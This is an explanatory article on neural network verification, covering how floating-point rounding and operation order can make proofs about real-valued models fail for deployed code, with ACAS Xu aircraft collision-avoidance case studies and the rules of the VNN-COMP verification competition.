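# Neural network verification that stops at the mathematical model: the gap between a proof and the deployed system

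## What a verifier proves and what a deployed network computes

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so a proof is appealing in aviation, driving and other settings where one bad output may kill people. Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers. More than a dozen exist, with a yearly competition and a shared file format.

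Nearly all of these proofs concern a mathematical function on the real numbers. The deployed product runs code that computes with rounded numbers, in an order that a library or compiler chose, on a particular chip. The function and the code usually agree to several digits, and nobody notices the difference. But a proof about the function applies to the code only if somebody has shown that rounding can't change the outcome, and in most cases nobody has shown this.

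### Networks, properties and verdicts

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns another list. It consists of simpler functions called layers, each applied to the result of the one before:

f(x) = ℓ_L( … ℓ_2(ℓ_1(x)) … )

A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies an activation function to each entry. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer computes ℓ(x) = max(0, Wx + b). Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed. A classifier outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

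Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of a property: if x lies in a set X of inputs, then f(x) lies in a set Y of outputs. The best-known example is robustness. Fix an input c and a small distance ε. The network is robust at c if

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies that x and c get the same predicted class.

A robustness certificate is a guarantee of this kind for a particular c and ε. A counterexample is an input in X that violates the property.

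A verifier takes a network and a property and returns one of three verdicts: the property holds, the property is false (normally with a counterexample), or unknown. The output of many tools looks backwards because they search for counterexamples. "Unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds, and "sat" means that one does.

The fastest tools check infinitely many inputs at once using methods built on bound propagation. The verifier starts from the range of each input, computes the range that each neuron in the first layer can take, and repeats this layer by layer up to the outputs. If the lower bound on the right class's score is higher than the upper bound on every other class's score, the property holds. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the computed ranges are generally wider than the values that actually occur. The verifier can then split X into pieces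 and try again on each, or return "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property fails, and complete if it always reaches a definite verdict given enough time. Time is a serious constraint because verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property. Manino and colleagues describe networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge. This probably helps explain why verifiers work from the simplest description of a network available.

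### Floating point, and why grouping matters

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a significand, which is a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 32-bit format, the default in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the significand; the 64-bit format uses 11 and 52. The significand also has a leading 1 that isn't stored, so its full length is 24 digits in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. Some accelerator chips are optimized for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

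With 24 digits, the spacing between neighbouring numbers grows as the numbers grow. Between 1 and 2 it is 2^-23, about a ten-millionth. From 2^24, which is 16,777,216, the spacing is 2, so 16,777,217 has no 32-bit representation at all. Neither does 0.1, whose binary expansion never ends. The machine therefore rounds after each operation, normally to the nearest representable number, and in a tie to the one whose last binary digit is 0. Leaving aside results too large or too tiny for the format, the effect of one operation is

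computed(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where ∘ is any of the four arithmetic operations and u is 2^-24 in the 32-bit format.

In 32-bit arithmetic, a rounding error of one part in sixteen million can change the result of a calculation from 1 to 0. This happens when 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is computed from left to right. The addition should give 16,777,217, which is halfway between the neighboring 32-bit values 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The tie rule rounds it to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, every step is exact and the answer is 1. The 32-bit machine also gets 1 if it does the subtraction first, as (2^24 − 2^24) + 1. The result therefore depends on the operation order, which is the sequence and grouping of the additions, and a network layer may add hundreds of products for a single neuron.

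The general bound makes the mechanism plain. As *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking floating-point networks within a tolerance, derives it, adding n numbers one after another gives an error of at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x_1| + … + |x_n|).

The last factor depends on the sizes of the individual terms, so when large terms cancel to give a small sum, the error can still be proportional to the large terms. For the three-term sum above, the error bound is about 4, while the true answer is 1.

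A toy classifier shows how this can produce a wrong class. It has one input x, two classes A and B, and a hidden layer of three neurons whose outputs are 2^24, x and 2^24. The first and third neurons ignore the input and return their bias. The score of A is the first output plus the second minus the third, so in exact arithmetic it equals x. The score of B is always 1/2. Let c = 5/4 and ε = 1/2, so that x ranges from 3/4 to 7/4. In exact arithmetic, A's score is then always at least 3/4, so the network chooses A for every x in the range and is robust at c.

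| Arithmetic | Order of the sum | A's score at x = 5/4 | A's score at x = 3/4 | Predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | any | 5/4 | 3/4 | A and A |
| 64-bit | left to right | 5/4 | 3/4 | A and A |
| 32-bit | left to right | 2 | 0 | A and B |
| 32-bit | 2^24 − 2^24 first | 5/4 | 3/4 | A and A |

When the program sums from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, it assigns class B to every x from 3/4 to 1, although it assigns class A to c itself. The two 32-bit rows use the same weights and number format and differ only in the order of a sum. The robustness certificate is therefore false for the program, even though it holds for the mathematical function. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but someone who wanted to mislead a verifier might build one.

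### From trained weights to a processor

Several steps lie between a trained network and the machine that runs it, and each can change the output.

Engineers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, where it exists as a program with weights. To pass it to other tools, they export it, usually to a file in the ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange). The file holds an exported graph, which lists the operations, the connections between them, and the stored weights. Export can alter the model. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that some exporters record the operations of a single run, so they can miss a branch that the run did not take. ONNX operators also come in numbered versions, so the meaning of a file depends partly on which version a tool assumes. *TORCHLEAN* also observes that a certificate for a network with the wrong image padding is still valid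 for that network, but does not cover the intended computation.

Next, a runtime library interprets the graph or a compiler turns it into machine code. The ONNX specification "does not pre-suppose or imply any particular method of runtime implementation", so an implementation can be an interpreter, a code generator or dedicated hardware. When the format defines an operator in terms of simpler ones, a runtime may use its own optimised routine instead.

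*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists what this freedom covers. Parallel hardware can add partial results in a different order from one run to the next. A library may choose among several algorithms for a convolution, the sliding-window operation central to image networks, and the paper cites GPU software that alternates between four of them. Optimisers merge neighbouring layers. Mathematical libraries approximate functions such as the exponential, and mainstream compilers do not always round those approximations correctly. All of these variants are different floating-point programs, even though mathematically they are the same network, or very nearly.

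The processor also affects the result. Many chips have a fused instruction that computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. Some hold intermediate values in registers with extra digits, which are lost if the compiler has to move a value to memory. Chips also differ in how they treat the very smallest numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) ran single multiplications and additions through TensorFlow and found that at 32 and 64 bits it replaces results this small with zero, with no supported way to turn this off. At 16 bits it conformed to the standard.

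In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues sort descriptions of a network by how much each one specifies. In level 0, every operator is a mathematical function on real numbers or integers. Level 1 adds the number format and what happens when a result falls outside its range. Level 2 adds the order of every elementary operation and the formulas that approximate functions like the exponential. Level 3 adds the hardware's registers, rounding mode and fused instructions, and how the compiler uses them. They count level 3 as reached when the target's predictions are bit-exact, meaning they match the training framework's in every bit. Each higher level reduces the possible discrepancy but takes more work to reach.

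Most verifiers analyze only the exported graph and read it at level 0. An ONNX file declares number types for its inputs and outputs, so some level 1 information is available. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes it as well known that many verifiers nonetheless treat ONNX models as functions over the reals.

### Two verification problems

Write f(x) for the exact-arithmetic model: the network as a function on real numbers, computed without rounding. Write r(x; E) for the deployed network, the code that computes it on a particular machine. E stands for the deployment environment, which takes in the number format, rounding, operation order, libraries, compiler and processor, and also the batch size, meaning how many inputs the machine handles together, since a library may pick a different routine for a different batch. Where repeated runs on one input can disagree, r(x;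 E) is a set of possible outputs and not a single one. There are then two problems:

- *For the model:* does f(x) lie in Y for every x in X?
- *For the deployment:* does every output in r(x; E) lie in Y, for every x in X that the machine can represent?

A verifier has theoretical soundness if the answer for the model is yes whenever the verifier returns "holds", and practical soundness if the answer for the deployment is yes whenever it does. George and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Szász and co-workers that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, and the toy classifier is an example.

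A "no" from the verifier doesn't necessarily carry over to the deployed network either. A counterexample on the real numbers may need an input that the machine can't represent, or rounding may push the output back into Y. Cordeiro and colleagues report that, on benchmarks from the annual competition, verifiers working in real arithmetic produced counterexamples that don't hold for the floating-point network. A false counterexample is less dangerous than a false certificate and easier to catch, since anyone can run the network on that input and check the output.

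The deployment question also has no answer until someone specifies E. A verdict for one processor and library version may not hold after either changes, and in the toy classifier, changing the order of additions in one sum is enough to reverse it. Proving the property for a whole family of environments, such as every possible order of every sum, would give a stronger guarantee but is usually harder.

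Until recently, users could not specify which of the two questions a verifier should answer, because the first version of VNN-LIB, the query language that most verifiers read, had no way to state a number type. The second version, by Roy and colleagues, requires one. A user can declare inputs and outputs as 32-bit floating point or as a special type called "real". By choosing "real", the user explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on the real numbers and acknowledges that the result may be wrong for the executed code. Requiring a type seems to me plainly better than leaving it unstated, with no drawbacks, but declaring a 32-bit type does not by itself ensure that the result holds for the executed code.

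The network's meaning still has to come from ONNX, which has no formal semantics. ONNX's documentation describes operators partly in prose and partly by pointing to other libraries. A working group formed in 2024 to define a safety-related subset of ONNX, but in May 2026 Roy and colleagues could not give a release date for it. Jenn presented the group's first results in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk.

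### Rounding enters twice

A verifier, like the network it checks, usually computes in floating point. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a complete verifier's guarantee assumes a network with arbitrary precision and a verifier that makes no errors, while in practice both round. Murray also distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the certifier's own computation.

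Rounding inside the verifier can undermine even theoretical soundness. If the true lower bound on a winning margin is slightly negative, it may come out slightly positive after a few thousand rounded operations, and the verifier then returns "holds". The standard remedy is directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the computed range always contains the true one.

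Few verifiers do this throughout. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot report a test on nine problems from a benchmark with known answers. They switched off the features that search for counterexamples by trial, to test the proof machinery alone. The leading verifier αβ-CROWN wrongly returned "holds" on an ordinary processor for two problems that have real counterexamples, and for one of them on a GPU as well. The GPU version of another tool, PyRAT, was wrong on the same two. PyRAT's ordinary version uses directed rounding, but it settled only one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot's own solver rounds outwards everywhere and made no errors, but it settled only two. The test doesn't isolate rounding as the cause of the wrong verdicts, and αβ-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in its competition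 settings. Still, the test gives an idea of how much careful arithmetic currently limits what verifiers can settle.

Suppose a verifier computes in exact fractions. For the toy classifier, it calculates that A's score lies between 3/4 and 7/4 and returns "holds", which is correct for f. But the 32-bit program that adds from left to right still predicts B at x = 3/4, because exact arithmetic removes the verifier's rounding but not the network's. Murray found the same problem with a real tool, a formally verified certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic. For some inputs, 32-bit execution contradicts its certificates.

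Directed rounding can cover the execution too, but only if the verifier matches the environment the program runs in. If the verifier computes in 32-bit arithmetic and adds from left to right, as the toy program does, its range for A's score is 0 to 2. That range includes B's score of 1/2, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown". If it does the subtraction first instead, the range is 3/4 to 7/4 and it returns "holds". That verdict is false for the left-to-right program, even though the verifier rounded every bound in the safe direction.

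### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a verifier analyses and the network that a machine executes. Their position paper was written by eleven researchers, several of whom build verifiers. They write that a network can be converted to ONNX, but that nothing translates the verified model back into the original implementation. Most publications on verification, they add, still implicitly assume that guarantees about the verified model extend to the implementation. They distinguish this from the "embedding gap", which is the difference between the numbers a network receives and the real-world quantities those numbers represent.

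To show that such differences matter, they cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy between repeats of one training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference across whole image-recognition pipelines. The first figure comes from repeating the training and the second includes camera noise and image processing, so neither measures the implementation gap of a fixed, trained network. They also cite better evidence, from researchers who searched for and found floating-point counterexamples to certificates from real-valued verifiers. Quantisation, which converts a network to small integers, removes the grouping problem but produces a new network that needs its own proof.

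They see two acceptable ways to close the gap. One is to verify the program that actually runs, using tools made for ordinary software. These tools handle machine numbers directly, but the size and complexity of neural network code make it hard to verify this way.

The other way is to keep the proof about f and show that it extends to the implementation. Suppose that, for every x in X, each score in r(x; E) is within Δ of the matching score in f(x). The margin between two classes can then shrink by at most 2Δ, so a proof that the exact margin always exceeds 2Δ also covers the implementation. In the toy classifier, B's score is exact and A's can be off by 1, so the exact margin would have to exceed 1, but it is only 1/4 at x = 3/4.

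## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks, from a proof about the model to finite-precision control

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing as the successor to TCAS, the warning system that large commercial aircraft must carry. An early version of ACAS Xu built from neural networks became one of the most popular test cases for verifiers, including in their annual competition.

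The designers of ACAS X treated an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, solved it in advance, and stored the answers in a large table that maps sensor measurements to advice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table for the unmanned version needs over 2 GB, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained a network to reproduce the table, and later replaced it with 45 smaller networks that made lookups faster and take up less than 3 MB in total. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports a 1,000-fold reduction in storage, with comparable performance in simulation.

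The system has seven inputs:

- the distance ρ from the protected aircraft (the "ownship") to the other aircraft (the "intruder")
- the angle θ from the ownship's heading to the intruder
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's
- the two speeds, v_own and v_int
- the time τ until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

The system chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The value of τ and the previous advisory determine which of 45 networks to run, one for each combination of nine τ values and five previous advisories. The selected network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and returns a score for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with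 the lowest score.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The third reads, in full:

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

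Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. So the intruder is about a third of a mile ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship, and the network must not advise that no turn is needed. The property applies to 42 of the networks, all except the three for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60 seconds or more. Reluplex proved it for all 42 in about eight hours of computing.

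It did this by searching for a counterexample. To the conditions above it adds the opposite of the conclusion, namely that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any other advisory. All of these constraints are linear, and so is everything in the network except the ReLUs. A ReLU with input x and output y has two cases:

- active: x ≥ 0 and y = x
- inactive: x ≤ 0 and y = 0

Once every ReLU has been assigned a case, only linear inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm, can decide whether they have a solution. If they have no solution under any assignment, there is no counterexample. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 possible assignments, far too many to try.

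Reluplex delays splitting a ReLU into its active and inactive cases for as long as it can. For example, it can check whether a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) gives an output of at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every variable at 0. It raises the network's output to 0.5 by raising the first ReLU's output to 0.5, while that ReLU's input is still 0. This violates the ReLU rule, so the solver raises the input to 0.5 too, which sets x to 0.5. The second ReLU then has input −0.5 and output 0, which satisfies the rule, so the solver has found a valid x without splitting either ReLU.

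In the aircraft experiments, the solver split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the range of other neurons, and a neuron whose input can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, they didn't need to split on the rest. The third property took 52,080 splits across the 42 networks.

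The other properties had mixed results. The solver took more than four days to prove the first, a limit on the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slow intruder, for 41 networks, and it timed out on four others. The fourth, about an intruder straight ahead and flying away more slowly, held for all 42 networks tested. Of the six properties that each concern one network, the solver proved four, timed out on one and found one false. The false one revealed a mismatch between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network. The second property was false for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

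### What those verdicts left out

On paper, the Reluplex algorithm is sound for real numbers. The program that produced the verdicts used 64-bit floating point, because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of steps. Every 5,000 steps, the program measured its accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations if the error was above 10^-6. Katz and colleagues write that this increases confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". Strictly speaking, then, the verdicts were not proofs even for the exact-arithmetic model. They also left out most of the system that would fly:

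- *Rounding in the network.* The solver analyses only the exact-arithmetic model.
- *The code.* Other software has to turn positions and velocities into ρ, θ and ψ, run the network and pick the lowest score.
- *Switching.* Each query concerns one network, but in flight the advisory from one network decides which network runs a second later. Even the list of networks is uncertain. Katz and colleagues give the sixth value of τ as 40 seconds, while Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give it as 50. One of these may be a misprint. But if the software picks the network with the nearest τ, as it does in Bak and Tran's traces, the two lists select different networks when τ is between 30 and 35 seconds or between 50 and 55.
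- *Motion.* A query covers a single run of a network, with no account of where the aircraft goes next.

Leaving out motion matters a great deal for the third property. At the lowest speeds it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn started then moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision, the event the system is meant to prevent, means coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. If the aircraft are already at the same altitude, the near-collision will happen even if every network satisfies the property.

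### Working backwards from a collision

Checking whether the system prevents collisions requires closed-loop verification, which follows the whole loop: the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the new positions become the next inputs. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer applied this to simpler networks inspired by ACAS X and proved some of them safe under bounded aircraft dynamics. Bak and Tran attempted it for the original 45 networks.

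The assumptions favour the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

The method works backward from collisions. It divides all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups by the aircraft's relative position, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the vertical separation is changing. For each group, it computes which states one second earlier could have led there, runs the networks on those states, and keeps the ones where the network would have issued the required advisory. It then steps back another second and repeats the process. If no states are left, the collisions in that group can't happen. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system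 is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

There are infinitely many earlier states, so Bak and Tran first round positions, speeds and headings to a grid. This step, which they call state quantisation, does not change the network's weights or internal arithmetic. When they find a collision, they replay it on the original system, without the grid, and use a finer grid if the collision disappears.

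The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, both aircraft are at the same altitude and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114. For the first seven seconds, the advisory is "clear of conflict". When the aircraft are 54,540 feet apart, it changes to a weak right turn for 47 seconds, which brings the ownship back towards the intruder's path. Strong right turns follow. After 61 seconds, the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees and the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight.

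The two results don't contradict each other, because none of the ten Reluplex properties covers any moment of this encounter. The encounter is also extreme, with the intruder flying almost ten times as fast as the ownship. When Bak and Tran drew encounters at random from the full operating range, with both aircraft at the same altitude, about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. That is rare, but the original safety evaluation also simulated 1.5 million encounters, and the random tests never came near some of the speeds at which the backward search found collisions.

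Bak and Tran consider a jump in the input angle θ a strong candidate for the cause of another collision. The angle runs from −π to π, so it jumps from one end of its range to the other when the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship. In this 159-second encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right exactly at the jump, a few seconds before the collision. A query about one network on one range of inputs would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

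Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower case, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million checks and about 32 minutes. It applies to the version with the grid and tests for collisions only once per second. At such speeds, two aircraft flying head-on can enter and leave the 500-foot zone between tests. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

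Their approach helps narrow the implementation gap because it runs the networks instead of reasoning about them. Its result therefore already includes the rounding inside each network, at least on the machine that did the checking. However, the deployed system would have to round its inputs to the same grid. Bak and Tran observe that such a system behaves like a large lookup table, the kind of table the networks were supposed to replace.

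### Rounding as a disturbance

The backward search runs each network on a finite list of inputs. VerSAILLE, a method from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, instead proves safety for all real inputs and for unlimited time. It starts from a control envelope, a rule listing the actions a controller may take in each state. A first proof shows that any controller obeying the envelope stays safe forever. It is written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical motion. A second proof shows that the network always picks an allowed action. This proof concerns only a single run of the network, so a verifier for exact-arithmetic models can produce it.

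The method's main aircraft example is VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The full set of networks is unsafe. For example, after an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, one network can advise a descent at that rate. But the two networks used when the current advisory is "do not climb" or "do not descend" passed.

These guarantees assumed real arithmetic for practical reasons. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, explain that the assumption makes it possible to use powerful solvers and network verifiers, and that reasoning about physical motion is already hard without rounding. Tools that handle a network's machine integers directly can't process the polynomial constraints that VerSAILLE needs.

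Their extension keeps the real-number proof and adds an error term. They illustrate it with a robot at distance p from a wall, which chooses a velocity v towards the wall for each control period of length T. The rule "v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p" is safe in exact arithmetic. But when the robot touches the wall, the only allowed velocity is 0, and any upward rounding drives it into the wall. The rule has to let the robot back away, because even if it brakes earlier, small errors can keep pushing it forward until it reaches the wall.

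Teuber and colleagues describe this as a game. A good player, Demon, chooses the control action, and a bad player, Angel, then changes it by any amount up to a limit δ. An envelope is robust if Demon always has an action that stays safe whatever Angel does. The network must then choose such an action every time. For a robot that can reverse, with a controller f, the condition is:

p ≥ 0 and |ε| ≤ δ implies p − T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0.

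The error ε is a real number, so existing verifiers can still check the condition. It can represent error from rounding, an imprecise motor, or both, and a similar term covers sensor errors.

In their example, T = 1 and the controller is f(p) = M − 100/(p + 10). With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, which leaves no room for error. With M = 9.5, a robot at the wall backs away at speed 0.5, and the controller is provably safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the velocity. The worst case is a robot at the wall whose sensor reads 0.25. The controller returns −0.256, the velocity error adds 0.25, and the robot still moves away at 0.006.

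A tool called Daisy then generates C++ code that keeps the rounding error within the proven limit. It chooses how many bits each variable needs in fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, and computes a guaranteed bound on the total rounding error. A Xilinx compiler can turn the code into a circuit for an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. For the robot, using 32 bits for every variable gives a rounding error of at most 0.00000537 and takes 68 clock cycles. Since the proof holds for errors up to 0.25, Daisy can limit each variable to at most 17 bits, which cuts the time to 30 cycles.

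Teuber and colleagues applied the method to two cruise-control networks and the two VerticalCAS networks that had passed in exact arithmetic. All four passed with the error term included.

| Network | Check in exact arithmetic | Check with error allowed | Code generation | Bits needed if all variables have the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h | 32 |
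| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 |
| VerticalCAS, "do not climb" | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h | 42 |
| VerticalCAS, "do not descend" | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h | 42 |

The earlier safety proof for the continuous cruise controller, which outputs an acceleration, allowed the car to approach the one in front as long as braking at full strength would still avoid a crash. That only works if the car brakes at exactly full strength, so the proof's envelope was not robust to rounding errors. Teuber and colleagues wrote a new envelope, proved it safe and robust, and showed that the existing network satisfies it even with an acceleration error of up to 1.0.

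The other three networks choose from a fixed list of actions. For some inputs, two actions have almost equal scores, so even a tiny error can change the choice. No amount of precision removes all such inputs. The method proves that wherever an error within the limit could change the action, the new action is also safe. This seems to me a better goal for a controller than a robustness certificate, under which every change of action would count as a failure.

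Allowing for error made the check at most about five times slower, a modest slowdown. Varying the number of bits per variable helped the generated code much less than in the robot example, saving only 2% to 6% of the bits with almost no effect on speed. The continuous cruise controller needs about 32 bits to guarantee an error below 1.0, but Daisy's worst-case bound is probably far above the errors that actually occur.

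The guarantee still depends on the Xilinx compiler and on how Teuber and colleagues rewrite the code. Daisy can't process the loops in typical network code, so they unroll the loops first and restore them afterwards. The code was also generated to use the whole error limit, which leaves no margin for imprecise brakes or control surfaces. For VerticalCAS, the result covers two networks from a set that is unsafe as a whole, whatever arithmetic is used.

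### What closed-loop verifiers model in 2026

Most closed-loop tools still leave out rounding in the controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth yearly comparison of such tools, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. Each problem has equations for the physical system, a network that reads the state at fixed intervals, a set of starting states and a safety or target condition. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

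One of the problems is a version of VerticalCAS with nine networks, one for each previous advisory, so it includes the switching that the Reluplex queries left out. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending, and it must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The pilot may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. The tools that attempted the problem did not cover every sequence of choices, and instead fixed a rule for the pilot:

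| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | holds | holds |
| 22.5 | holds | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach give the same verdicts in all eight cases, and JuliaReach gives the same verdicts in the four it was run on. The networks don't cause the failures in the two fastest descents, because even with the strongest climb the problem allows, an ownship starting 129 feet above the intruder would be within 100 feet of it after two seconds.

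Verdicts also depend on how a tool models timing. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network responds continuously instead of at fixed intervals. On a pendulum-balancing problem, it found a violation of a property that the other three tools proved.

None of the 12 problems specifies a number format for the controller or an allowance for its rounding errors. The closest problem, steering a simple vehicle, adds an error of up to 0.0001 to the acceleration. In principle, that could cover rounding in the network's acceleration output, but not in its steering output. However, JuliaReach treats the error as an unknown constant, while a rounding error can change every time the network runs.

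## The annual verification competition and its one verdict per exported file

The ACAS Xu networks also appear regularly in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. The organisers give every verifier the same problems, on rented machines of equal cost, and rank the tools by score. Most of the best-known verifiers take part, so the rules are a good guide to what the field accepts as a verified network.

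### One instance, from file to score

The competition's basic unit is an instance, which consists of a network, a property and a time limit. According to the VNN-COMP website, whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of instances) supplies the networks as ONNX files and the properties as VNN-LIB files. The teams supply scripts that install and run their tools.

In one ACAS Xu instance, a tool must determine whether a network satisfies the third Reluplex property, which covers an intruder approaching almost head-on. The ONNX file holds the network's roughly 13,000 weights and biases. In the VNN-LIB file, the inputs are named X0 to X4 and the scores Y0 to Y4. The file describes a counterexample by giving the allowed range of each input and requiring Y0, the score for "clear of conflict", to be no higher than any other score. The tool must find inputs that satisfy all these constraints or show that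 none exist.

The verifier has 116 seconds to return a verdict on each instance, so all 186 ACAS Xu instances fit within the benchmark's six-hour limit. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of about eleven minutes per network for the same property.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the scoring:

- a correct "holds" or "violated": 10 points
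- a wrong answer: minus 150 points
- "unknown", a crash or a timeout: 0 points

One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen right ones. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across benchmarks.

The exported file sometimes differs greatly from the system that inspired it, even before rounding is considered. One benchmark concerns networks that help a database find its records. The original design uses several small networks and a switch that picks one of them. Most verifiers can't handle that design, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. In a benchmark on electrical power grids, the proposers built the check of the grid's physical limits into the network itself because VNN-LIB 1.0 had no sine or cosine. These substitutions are sensible for a contest, but a "holds" verdict for the substitute proves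 nothing about the original. Roy and colleagues make a similar complaint about properties that involve several networks. Version 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so users merged the files first and verified a combined network that nobody would deploy.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted for, and the extended track had 9. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

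The 2026 results came out in Lisbon on 24 July. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the competition had 13 tools from eleven teams, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances with one wrong answer. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came a close second with no wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Agate came last with 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes part of the poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers count a missing counterexample as a wrong answer, so many wrong answers don't necessarily mean many false proofs.

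### Violations get executed and proofs do not

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools return different verdicts, the one that returned "violated" has to supply an input that proves it. The organisers run the network on that input in ONNX Runtime, a library that executes ONNX files, and check whether the output violates the property. They ignore any output the tool itself reported.

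The organisers have no comparable test for a "holds" verdict, because they could not run the network on every input in the set and the tools don't have to submit a proof. The verdict is scored as correct and earns 10 points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample in time.

The 2023 competition shows how weak this check can be. It included a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image network. The proposers had already removed most instances with easily found counterexamples, and no participant found any in the rest. The team behind the verifier Marabou reported that every property held. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) says this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

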